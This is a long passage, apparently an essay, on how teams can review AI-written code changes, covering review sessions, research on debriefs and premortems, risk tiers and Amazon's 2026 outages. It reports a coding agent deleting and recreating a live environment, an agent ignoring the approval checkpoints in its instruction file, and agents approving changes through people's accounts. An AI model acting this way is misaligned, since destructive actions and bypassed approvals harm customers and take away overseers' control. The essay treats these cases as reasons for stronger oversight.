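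A pause-and-learn session is useful for checking what everyone took for granted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, and 51% of respondents said that problems are hard to spot in plausible-looking code, which hints at the need for such a check. A session doesn't replace code review, because a meeting of six people is even slower than line-by-line review. In the same survey, 69% of the 202 who answered agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code.

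AI systems could also write retrospectives. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes that, after every pull request, an agent should summarise the change and the reasons for its design, while another tool collects figures on the review. This would give later reviewers some history and give a pause-and-learn session some material to discuss. But the agent would work from what people had written down, and they knew the rule about double charges without having recorded it.

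### What software teams have tried so far

*Cognitive debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that, seven or eight weeks into a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. Storey calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt", which is close to the "understanding and ownership debt" that Rahman and colleagues describe.

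Storey suggests regular checkpoints where a team rebuilds its understanding through code reviews, retrospectives or other discussions. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) adds walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write. These were recommendations. Storey was still asking readers for practices that work in real teams in *cognitive debt revisited* (2026), nine days after the first post.

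Practitioners have since proposed many such practices. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. Some recommend reviewing AI-heavy changes in every sprint, a work period that often lasts two weeks. Others suggest walkthroughs or "understanding-rebuilding sessions". One proposes a quarterly audit in which a team picks frequently changed files that AI helped write and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Tavantzis and colleagues call for research into whether such practices work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

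The nearest real case is a retrospective recounted in *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026), a brief staff post from mabl, which sells software-testing tools. A team held the retrospective after shipping one of its first projects on its new agent framework. A colleague said that bad code worried them less than shipping a change they had never properly understood. The writer now asks "can I explain why this change is correct" before shipping anything. The meeting evidently brought out a worry that passing tests would not have revealed, but the post doesn't describe how the team ran the session or whether later changes had fewer faults.

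There seems to be no published account of a pause-and-learn session on an AI-written change, so the version below is a proposal. It combines Goddard's procedure with silent writing and imagining failure, both taken from the premortem.

### A version for AI-written changes

The payment team makes 50 changes a day, so it can't discuss them all. Suppose it holds one session every two weeks, on a single change out of roughly 500. It would usually choose a change that is in a staged release and could do harm that a rollback wouldn't undo, such as taking money from customers. Every third session could use a change drawn at random, because a team that always chooses changes that look risky will never examine a fault in one that looks like routine tidying. A near miss should bring the next session forward. The organisation should decide in advance whether the release has to wait for the session.

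Reviewing one change takes less time and fewer people than reviewing a phase of a satellite project. An hour is enough for about six participants: the engineer who instructed the AI, the reviewer, the engineer on call, someone who knows the older code, someone from customer support, and a facilitator from another team.

Goddard's rule that those who did the work should attend is harder to follow when an agent did most of it. Since the agent's own explanations may be unreliable, the facilitator prepares one page from the audit trail instead:

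- the original instruction, word for word
- the files the agent read and those it changed
- the edits that altered how the software behaves, in plain language
- the situations that the tests simulated
- the measurements that the team is watching during the release

Someone who knows the code has to help choose the edits and may leave out an important one, so the full log should be open on a screen during the session.

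An AI-generated guide to the change, like those Google Cloud describes attaching to pull requests, can also help. The facilitator should hand it out only after people have written their own answers, so that it doesn't influence those answers.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The facilitator explains the rules and checks on actions from the last session |
| 5–15 | The engineer explains the instruction, and the group goes through the one-page summary |
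| 15–25 | Everyone writes answers to the prompts, in silence |
| 25–35 | Each person reads out one answer at a time, the most junior first |
| 35–50 | The group discusses the two or three most serious concerns |
| 50–60 | The group turns each concern into an action with an owner and a date |

Silent writing keeps the first speaker from steering the discussion. USAID Learning Lab's *Making the Case for Reflection at Work* warns that a review won't capture the full picture if one or two vocal people dominate it. When the Developer Success Lab tried out its kit, some engineers had already thought a great deal about the subject and others not at all, so the kit gives everyone at least five minutes to write. People post their answers on a shared board as they write, which can give others ideas. For a code change, the answers should probably stay hidden until everyone has finished, because agreement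 is more informative when people reach it separately.

The participants answer four prompts.

**Which assumption did nobody check?** In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey imagines an agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement early on and then follows that reading consistently. The code would contain no inconsistencies to reveal the mistake, so people have to compare the agent's assumptions with what they themselves know.

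**Who is affected but absent?** For a payment service, this might be customers, the card processor or the staff who reconcile the accounts. The group picks someone to consider the change from each absent party's position. If an answer matters and nobody in the group knows it, they call the absent party.

**What would reveal that the change is wrong?** Each answer should name something observable, such as two charges for one order. The group then checks whether anyone is looking for it.

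**What can none of us explain?** According to one source that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, the author of a change should be able to explain how it normally works, how it can fail, and why they chose that approach. If nobody in the room can, someone needs to be responsible for closing that gap.

Once people have discussed their own answers, they can ask an AI model which assumptions they missed. The model may well add good ones, and asking it last keeps its list from crowding out theirs.

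The audit trail is meant to show who did what, but people speak more freely in a session that doesn't attribute remarks. To allow for both, the team can limit the session notes to the change, the date, the concerns, and the resulting actions with their owners' names. Nobody writes down who raised a doubt or admitted not understanding something. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly advise against using measures of comprehension to judge individuals.

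### The session on the payment change

Suppose the team holds its session on 10 March, the first day of the staged release, when 1% of traffic uses the new retry code. The summary shows a shorter wait, a reorganised retry loop and tidying in six other files. The participants write for ten minutes, then read out their answers to the first prompt.

| Participant | An assumption that nobody checked |
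|---|---|
| Engineer who gave the instruction | Two seconds is long enough for the processor to answer |
| Reviewer | The tests cover every way the processor can behave |
| Engineer on call | Fewer failed payments means the change is working |
| Engineer who knows the older code | The processor can still recognise a retry as a repeat |
| Support worker | A customer who gets no confirmation hasn't paid |

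The support worker's answer leads the group to ask what happens when the processor takes the money but its response gets lost. The engineer who knows the older code explains that the processor recognises the reference number and doesn't charge again. The facilitator asks how they know this is still true. Someone opens the session log, finds the 10:11 edit, and reads that the code now creates the number inside the retry loop.

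A real group might not get that far. It could spend all fifteen minutes discussing whether two seconds is long enough, or the engineer who knows the older code could be on holiday. But the group doesn't have to find the fault itself, because what the reviewer and the support worker say is enough to suggest a test for a lost answer. That test would find the fault even if nobody remembered what the reference number was for.

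The answers to the third prompt show that the team is watching the wrong measurement. Everyone agrees that two successful charges for one order would prove the change wrong, but the engineer on call points out that the team has no alert for them. The session ends with three actions.

| Action | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Add a test in which the simulated processor charges the card but sends no answer. After the retry, the order must have exactly one successful charge. | Engineer who gave the instruction | 11 March |
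| Add an alert for any order with two successful charges, and look for such orders since the release began | Engineer on call | 11 March |
| Write the rule against double charges, and the reason for it, into the guidelines that coding agents read | Engineer who knows the older code | 13 March |

The engineer should run the new test on the agent's code before anyone repairs it. The test should fail there and pass on the old code. If it passes on both, it probably doesn't reproduce the lost answer and wouldn't catch the same problem later. If a coding agent writes the test, it should work from the rule in a new session.

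If the team keeps the release at 1% until the test passes, one or two customers are likely to pay twice, compared with about 300 in the original story. The engineer on call would find them through the search for duplicate charges, and the shop could refund them before they noticed.

The third action also spreads the lesson to other teams. Using Volvo's filter, the payment team would ask who else might have the same problem. The refund service probably retries requests too, and could send a customer's refund twice. Rogers preferred to pass on such lessons in person, because people can ask questions. Coding agents read guidelines, so writing lessons down may be more useful for a software team than it was at Goddard.

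A rule should be recorded with its reason. Day and Rogers describe how Goddard linked its engineering rules to the cases behind them, so that people could judge whether a rule applied and discuss exceptions sensibly. For example, the rule "Create the reference number once per order" would be wrong if the shop later let customers pay in two instalments. An agent or engineer who knew that the number exists to prevent repeat charges could see that each instalment needs its own number, and that retries of that instalment should reuse it.

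Some concerns will be beyond the team's control. If the company's leaders have set a target for merged changes, as at the firm that He and colleagues studied, people may see no point in discussing the pressure to approve quickly. Fillip found the same reluctance at Goddard and argues that these are the issues managers most need to hear about. The payment team could assign its manager to discuss the target with whoever set it, with a due date as for any other action.

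### Practising before anything fails

The session is a drill because it happens on a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Goddard projects should include their sessions in the lessons-learned plan, which is part of the overall project plan. A software team can do the same by scheduling the next six sessions and agreeing who will facilitate them. If the team waits for a suitable occasion, its first session will probably follow an incident, when people are tired, customers are angry, and admitting ignorance may sound like admitting fault.

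A fixed date also makes the team examine changes that seem to have gone well. In Rogers and Fillip's slides, a chart of decisions and their outcomes marks a wrong decision that happens to turn out right as producing no lessons. The payment change would have been such a case in any month when the processor answered every request.

In a session, people practice things they rarely do in ordinary work, such as reading an agent's log together, doubting a change that has passed its tests, and asking questions that may sound basic. A junior engineer who has asked ten such questions about harmless changes should find it easier to ask one about a dangerous change. The session takes an hour even when the team finds nothing, and after several quiet sessions a busy team will be tempted to cancel the next one.

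The team can check whether its sessions find faults by presenting a change known to contain one, with the same advance consent as for faults planted in code reviews. Every few months, the facilitator could take an old change that caused an incident elsewhere in the company, remove any mention of the outcome, and present it as the day's subject. If the participants finish the hour without proposing a test that would have caught the fault, the facilitator reveals it, and the group works out which prompt, document or person was missing.

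## What experiments show about structured team reviews

A team can use old changes with known faults to check whether its own sessions work, but these checks yield only a few results a year. Researchers have tested comparable reviews on thousands of people, mostly in medical simulations and psychology laboratories and seldom on software developers.

### Whether debriefs improve performance

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 individuals and teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only debriefs, also called after-action reviews, that discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information, involved the participants actively, and aimed at learning without judging anyone. Goddard's sessions meet all four conditions, but performance appraisals don't, so these results don't support sessions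 that managers use to rank engineers.

The average effect was d = 0.67. This measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely results vary:

d = (average with debriefs − average without) / standard deviation

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect as a 25% improvement, a figure others repeat. The percentages in their tables match a change in rank rather than a 25% gain in output. If results follow a bell curve, the average team with debriefs does better than about 75% of teams without them, instead of 50%. The gain in output depends on how much teams differ. If teams find 10 faults on average in an exercise, with a standard deviation of 3, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations means about two more faults. With a standard deviation of 1, it means less than one more.

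Three samples had extremely large effects, and leaving them out lowers the average to 0.54. Effects were also larger in studies that used subjective ratings (1.07) than in those that used objective measures (0.58). A software team that asks its members whether a session was useful may therefore overestimate how useful it was.

The extreme samples also change the picture of which features matter.

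| Comparison | Effect, all samples | Effect without the three extremes |
|---|---|---|
| With a facilitator / without | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.25 |
| Team debriefs: team's performance measured / individuals' | 1.20 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.41 |
| With video or similar aids / without | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.62 |
| Simulated task / real work | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.56 |

The evidence that reviews work better with a facilitator includes only two samples without one. *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) compared team-led and instructor-led debriefs directly. Forty operating-room teams went through a simulated crisis, held a debrief led by either the team itself or an instructor, and were tested again. Both groups improved by similar amounts. A payment team that can't find an outside facilitator therefore has no strong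 reason to cancel its review.

Longer debriefs didn't seem to be more effective either, based on the 17 samples that reported length. The average debrief lasted 18 minutes, and teams typically held about three.

A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a larger average effect, 0.79, according to Muñoz et al. (2022). The later meta-analysis covered 61 studies, probably including many from the earlier one. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates its quality as fairly low because it didn't analyse how much results varied between studies and its checks for publication bias had mixed results. The larger effect is therefore not a good reason to expect more from debriefs.

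Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike software development. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 40 came from simulations and 28 from medicine, so at most six could have been software teams doing their ordinary work. The task also differs, because a surgical team might debrief one simulated emergency and then handle another, whereas the payment team has to find a fault in a change that already exists. The debrief studies are therefore better evidence that repeated reviews will help people handle later AI-written changes than that any single review will expose a moved reference number.

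### Imagining that the plan has failed

The claim made for premortems is more directly about finding hidden problems. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* cites a 1989 experiment as evidence that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Consultants and managers have repeated this claim ever since.

The experiment in *Back to the Future*, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, found that people who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The difference came more from the certainty of the outcome than from whether people placed it in the past or the future. The experiment did not measure correctness, and Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers never assessed the quality of the reasons. If the payment group would normally write ten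 reasons for failure, it might write thirteen after imagining that the change had failed, but the extra three help only if one of them leads to the lost answer from the processor.

Klein, Veinott and Wiggins later tested the method in a study summarised in the *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* (2010) of ISCRAM, a conference on crisis-management systems. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others critiqued the plan, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or served as a baseline. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most, about twice as much as the lists did, according to Collins. When people then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

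Nobody checked whether the flu plan would have worked, so the experiment can't show whether people became more accurate or just more doubtful. More doubt would have helped the payment reviewer, who trusted the change because its tests had passed, but it would be a drawback when reviewing the many changes that are sound.

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew which serious problems the original planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of these problems, and judges who didn't know which method each team had used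 rated the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible more often. There were only around 20 teams, and results from a torpedo plan may not carry over to a payment service. But the task was close to that of a pause-and-learn session, because experienced people were looking for real, overlooked faults in a technical plan.

A premortem can also draw people's attention to causes they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy-football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, but people blamed the imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the comparison groups to do anything to improve their results. The participants worked alone on personal goals,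 so a team with a shared technical problem may behave differently. Still, the payment team could easily spend its session agreeing, correctly, that the processor is unreliable, without working out how the new code behaves when the processor fails. To keep the discussion on something it can change, the team can ask what its own code would do in each imagined failure and turn the answer into a test with an owner.

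The number of reasons people must list also affects how likely failure seems to them. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. Three ways to fail come to mind easily, which makes failure feel likely. Twelve are hard to think of, and students who had to list that many responded much like those who had listed three ways to succeed. A facilitator who demands a long list of possible faults may therefore reassure people that there are few, so it is safer to ask each person for two or three.

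### Assigned and sincere dissent

Some teams appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), comparing groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas from the others than any version of the role did. In a companion experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had dealt with the opposing case once someone had argued it as a role.

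Assigning someone to criticize a proposal is still better than having no criticism. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after receiving a single expert recommendation that nobody challenged.

This is a reason for software teams to invite someone with real doubts about a change. The support worker in the payment session hears from customers who see no confirmation and try again, and so has a real reason to doubt that faster retries are safe. A payments engineer assigned to speak for customers would have to imagine such a reason and could drop it at the first counterargument. When no suitable person is available, the assigned role is a reasonable substitute, but phoning someone in support may be more useful.

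### Why groups discuss what everybody already knows

A group may not hear what its members know, even when the right people are invited. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the facts. When every member received all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate.

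In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member knew only a few of the best candidate's strengths. Together, the four members still had all the facts they needed to identify the best candidate, but the facts each one had favoured someone else. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

Simple probability explains part of the problem. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. The chance that a group hears it is

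P(mentioned) = 1 − (1 − 0.3)^k

where k is the number of people who know it. In a group of six, a fact that everyone knows has an 88% chance of coming up. If only one person knows it, the chance is 30%. Repetition makes the difference larger, because people who hear a familiar fact can confirm it and add to it, while someone with an unfamiliar fact has to defend it alone.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the effect in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), which combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that discussed more of the facts that only one member knew made better decisions.

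This is the strongest reason to have people write before they speak. In the formula, writing raises the chance that the only person who knows a fact will mention it, because everyone has to write something and read it out, even if nobody else has raised the subject. People still won't write down a fact they consider irrelevant, so the prompt must make it seem relevant. The support worker would probably say nothing if asked "Any concerns?" but would probably mention the fact if asked what customers do when they see no confirmation.

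Research on generating ideas also supports starting alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which brainstorming groups produced fewer unique ideas than people working individually. In the paper's own experiment, 43 students did a premortem on a cybersecurity plan, either alone or with group discussion, and the change in their confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference, and the researchers didn't count the ideas. Still, the result gives teams little reason to think that ten minutes of silence will weaken a premortem.

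In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned early which option others preferred paid less attention to the facts and made worse choices. The payment group should therefore start by sharing assumptions and observations, and discuss whether to continue the release only at the end. Code platforms usually show earlier approvals to each new reviewer. Hiding them until the reviewer has written a comment might help, though these experiments didn't involve code review.

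### How a checklist can become a formality

A practice that works when people choose it can lose its effect when an organisation requires it. Surgery provides the best-documented case.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity, and others prompt discussion, such as the surgeon describing any steps that could go wrong.

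Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no separate control group, so other improvements, or staff taking more care because researchers were watching, may account for some of the gain.

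Ontario then promoted the checklist throughout the province and required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues' *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
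|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both of Ontario's differences were small enough to be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more deaths, but they rule out the fall of nearly half that Haynes and colleagues reported.

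Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, replied in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the Ontario hospitals had probably not used the checklist properly, despite the use they reported. Ticking the boxes doesn't help unless surgical teams also carry out the steps, and three months is a short time for them to change their habits.

That reply could be used to excuse any failure, so it needs evidence about what people actually did. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy and colleagues, 2012) compared records with direct observation at a children's hospital in Texas. The records showed the part of the checklist before the first cut as completed in all 142 operations, but observers saw no team carry out all 13 checkpoints, and the average was four. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist with training at two hospitals and randomised the order in which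 surgical specialties started using it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Leape's explanation is therefore plausible, although nobody measured use closely enough in Ontario to confirm it.

A code platform's list of approvals is similar to the hospital's perfect record. If a company requires every team to hold a pause-and-learn session and counts the meetings, teams will hold them, but the count won't show whether they were useful. The company would learn more from counting the tests, alerts and changes of plan that came out of the sessions, and from occasionally having someone from another team sit in. Even those counts can become targets, so a better check is to occasionally hold a session on an old change with a known fault and see whether the team finds it.

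### Prompts that make people think before accepting AI output

Sessions cover only a few changes, so a team might want something similar in everyday review. One approach is the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by making people give their own answer before they see an AI system's suggestion.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to decide first, wait, or ask for the suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply received one with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. A reviewer with a backlog of requests may resent such an interruption when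 it would be most useful.

More recent experiments vary what people read alongside the suggestion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) had participants find the shortest routes through networks and correct short texts. Some received an AI suggestion with a full explanation, and others received only part of the explanation and had to work out the rest. Those given the partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A complete, polished pull request description could similarly discourage reviewers from working things out themselves.

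In *"It Makes You Think"* (2025), Drosos and colleagues at Microsoft asked 24 people to draw up shortlists in a spreadsheet using AI. Some saw brief notes challenging each AI suggestion with its risks, limits and alternatives. The notes prompted some of them to question the criteria and consider other options. With so few participants, the study is more useful for showing how people respond to such notes than for measuring whether they make better decisions.

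These experiments were short, and none involved reviewing code for an employer. Surgical teams skipped most of a checklist that could prevent a death, so developers will probably learn to dismiss a pop-up that appears on each of 50 daily changes. Reviewers are more likely to keep answering a prompt if it appears rarely and needs an answer specific to the change. Before showing the agent's description of the new retry code, the platform could ask the reviewer what will happen if the first charge succeeded but the response was lost. Somebody has to know enough to write that question, and a general one such as "Have you considered the risks?" is easy to answer yes to without thinking.

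### Testing the method on AI-written changes

AI-written changes break one assumption behind the hidden-profile experiments, that the group's members together know all the facts they need. No one on the payment team knew that the agent had moved the reference number, because it was recorded only in the code and the session log. Even if the team members had shared everything they knew, they would have missed the change unless someone brought in the record. The one-page summary from the audit trail is therefore as important as the discussion.

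The studies also don't compare a team review with the same hours of individual work, which is the comparison that matters most to a busy team. They usually compare a debrief with no debrief, or a premortem with another kind of discussion. An hour-long session with six people uses six hours of work, and one experienced engineer could spend those six hours reading the change and writing tests. The group has the advantage when the missing knowledge is spread across several jobs, as in the payment example, but the engineer may well do better at finding a subtle fault inside a single algorithm.

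A company could test this with old changes that contain known faults. It would randomly assign each change to either a group for one hour or one engineer for six hours, then count how often each method produced a test that caught the fault. If one method caught 30% of the faults and the other 60%, the company would need about 40 changes per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single team running one trial every two weeks would take about three years to complete all 80. Twenty teams could finish in eight weeks, but results from the same team tend to be similar, so the company should plan for more trials.

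## Deciding which changes need a person and when work should stop

If the payment team divides eight hours of review time equally among its 50 daily changes, each gets less than ten minutes. Teams this short of time already let some changes through unread, often without having decided which. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, found a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any human or AI review. A team that decides in advance which changes can go unread can save its time for changes like the new retry code.

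### Sorting changes by the harm they could do

A rough formula shows which properties of a change matter:

expected harm = p × n × c

Here p is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, n is the number of people it affects before someone stops it, and c is the harm to each person that remains after a rollback. Blast radius determines n, and reversibility determines c. Novelty raises p, because the tests have not been run on similar changes and the reviewers have not seen any.

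Nobody can measure p for a single change, so teams sort changes with simple questions. O'Reilly suggests asking whether the change directly controls access, money or data integrity, whether a bug could cause more than 15 minutes of downtime, and whether the team can roll the change back without manual work. O'Reilly puts a change in the top tier if any answer is yes, but for the last question it should be no, since an easy rollback makes a change safer. That question should also cover the effects of the change, because rolling back the retry code takes minutes but doesn't return anyone's money.

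The tiers below adapt O'Reilly's scheme to the payment team.

| Tier | Typical changes | Checks before merging | Checks during release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving money, controlling access, deleting data, or anything else with effects that a rollback can't undo | Separate pull request; full session log; tests written from stated rules; a person who knows the code reads every line | Staged release with an automatic stop for the worst outcome |
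| 2 | Features that customers see, if a rollback would fully undo a fault | A person checks the design and the tests; a separate AI reviewer reads the code | Staged release with ordinary alerts |
| 3 | Wording, formatting and small internal tools | Automated tests and a separate AI reviewer; a person reads a random sample | Ordinary release, with rollback available |

A change moves up one tier if it is novel, for example if it is one of the first changes by a new model or edits code that nobody on the team has touched for a year.

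The payment change belongs in Tier 1 because it controls when the shop charges a card. It is also new to the team because the agent rebuilt the retry loop. The tidying in six neighbouring files would probably be Tier 3 as a separate pull request, but it gets Tier 1 checks while it is in the same pull request as the retry code.

Suppose four of the day's 50 changes are in Tier 1, 14 in Tier 2 and 32 in Tier 3. The team could spend an hour on each Tier 1 change, 15 minutes on each Tier 2 change, and ten minutes on each of three randomly chosen Tier 3 changes. The total is still eight hours, but the retry code gets six times as much review time as before.

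The drawback is that nobody reads 29 of the changes, so a wrong rating can be harmful. If one Tier 3 change in a hundred belongs in Tier 1, the team misrates one about every three working days. Reading three changes a day would turn up a misrated one only about every seven weeks. The sample can show that the sorting is unreliable, but it won't catch most of the mistakes.

O'Reilly recommends a program that labels each pull request according to the files it changes. The rating then doesn't depend on the submitter, who may be in a hurry, or on the agent's description, which made the payment change sound routine. But if the two-second wait were in a general settings file, the program might rate a change to it as trivial. Anyone should therefore be able to raise a rating, but lowering one should require a second person and a recorded reason.

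For Tier 1 changes, O'Reilly also suggests that the coding agent explain its work and question the engineer about it. One engineer submits agent-written code only after passing a five-question quiz on it. This could help people understand the code, but if the agent has misunderstood something, the quiz may repeat the mistake.

### Separating the author from the reviewer

O'Reilly's firmest rule is that an agent must never be the only reviewer of a change it wrote. Otherwise it can repeat a misunderstanding from the code in its review, as it does in tests written in the same session.

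O'Reilly presents the rule as applying to every tier, but allows a single agent to build and check Tier 2 changes if the tests are stronger. That exception is hard to justify when the same agent may also have written the tests. O'Reilly estimates from practitioners' own accounts that a second agent roughly doubles the computing cost and a human reviewer adds 15 to 30 minutes. The extra computing cost is small for most changes.

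A different model is a more independent reviewer than a new session of the same model. A person is more independent still, and may know things that no model has read. A new session or another model can review Tier 3 changes, but Tier 1 changes need a person other than the engineer who instructed the agent, because that engineer is effectively one of the authors.

The code platform has to enforce this, but enforcement can fail when agents use people's accounts. The payment agent works through the engineer's account, so the platform can block that account from approving the change. But if a colleague's agent approves the change through the colleague's account, the platform will record a human sign-off that no human gave. Agents therefore need their own accounts, without permission to approve Tier 1 changes.

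Instructions to the agent are a weaker barrier. Thoughtworks' *How to implement effective review gates for AI-assisted development* describes a developer who built a small software library with an agent that was told to stop for permission after every test and at each milestone. The developer found the smaller reviews easier, but the agent didn't reliably follow the rules in its instruction file, and nothing else enforced them. The developer's judgement also got worse with tiredness, when it was tempting to approve the work without proper review just to see the next feature working.

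### Amazon's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's online store had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes two of them. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped trigger the incident, which caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The outage on 5 March reportedly led to the loss of 6.3 million orders. It followed a change that someone had deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

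The second outage lasted nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, asked staff to attend the next weekly operations meeting, which is normally optional. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with features including a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards. Roytburg writes that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

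The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Business Insider reported a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on these systems would have to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal approval tool, and pass automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called these measures "controlled friction".

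Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It described the incidents as unrelated and said that only one had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one person's error spread further than it should have. It also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports the reset and includes the same denial of the senior sign-off rule.

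The two accounts are partly compatible. Amazon's statement covers one week, whereas Treadwell traced the trend back to the third quarter of 2025. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code. It is harder to accept that the wiki incident had nothing to do with AI, because Amazon itself says the engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. But a person reading the same wiki might have made the same mistake, and nobody outside Amazon has published records that would show how much the tool contributed.

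Later accounts have dropped these uncertainties. O'Reilly links the outages to AI-assisted code that Amazon shipped without checks, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the senior reviews as fact. A clearer case of an agent causing damage occurred at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to calculate costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon called the outage an extremely limited event affecting one service in parts of mainland China.

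Both sides describe systems that let a single mistake spread too far, whatever AI contributed in March. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes Business Insider's finding that two-person approval was sometimes missing or bypassed, and that some corrupted data took hours to repair. These are failures of basic change control, and producing code faster gives them more chances to cause harm.

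The reset should have ended in June. Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra friction reduced incidents. Its later statements on engineering concern how to judge developers' work. In October it published a memo to its engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed and warns that using them as targets could do harm, but it also says they currently correlate well with the results Amazon wants. In November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that an Amazon team had taken a new AI model from concept to public release in under a week.

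### Whether senior sign-off adds scrutiny

Even if Amazon never adopted the senior sign-off rule, other companies may consider one. Wharton recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers.

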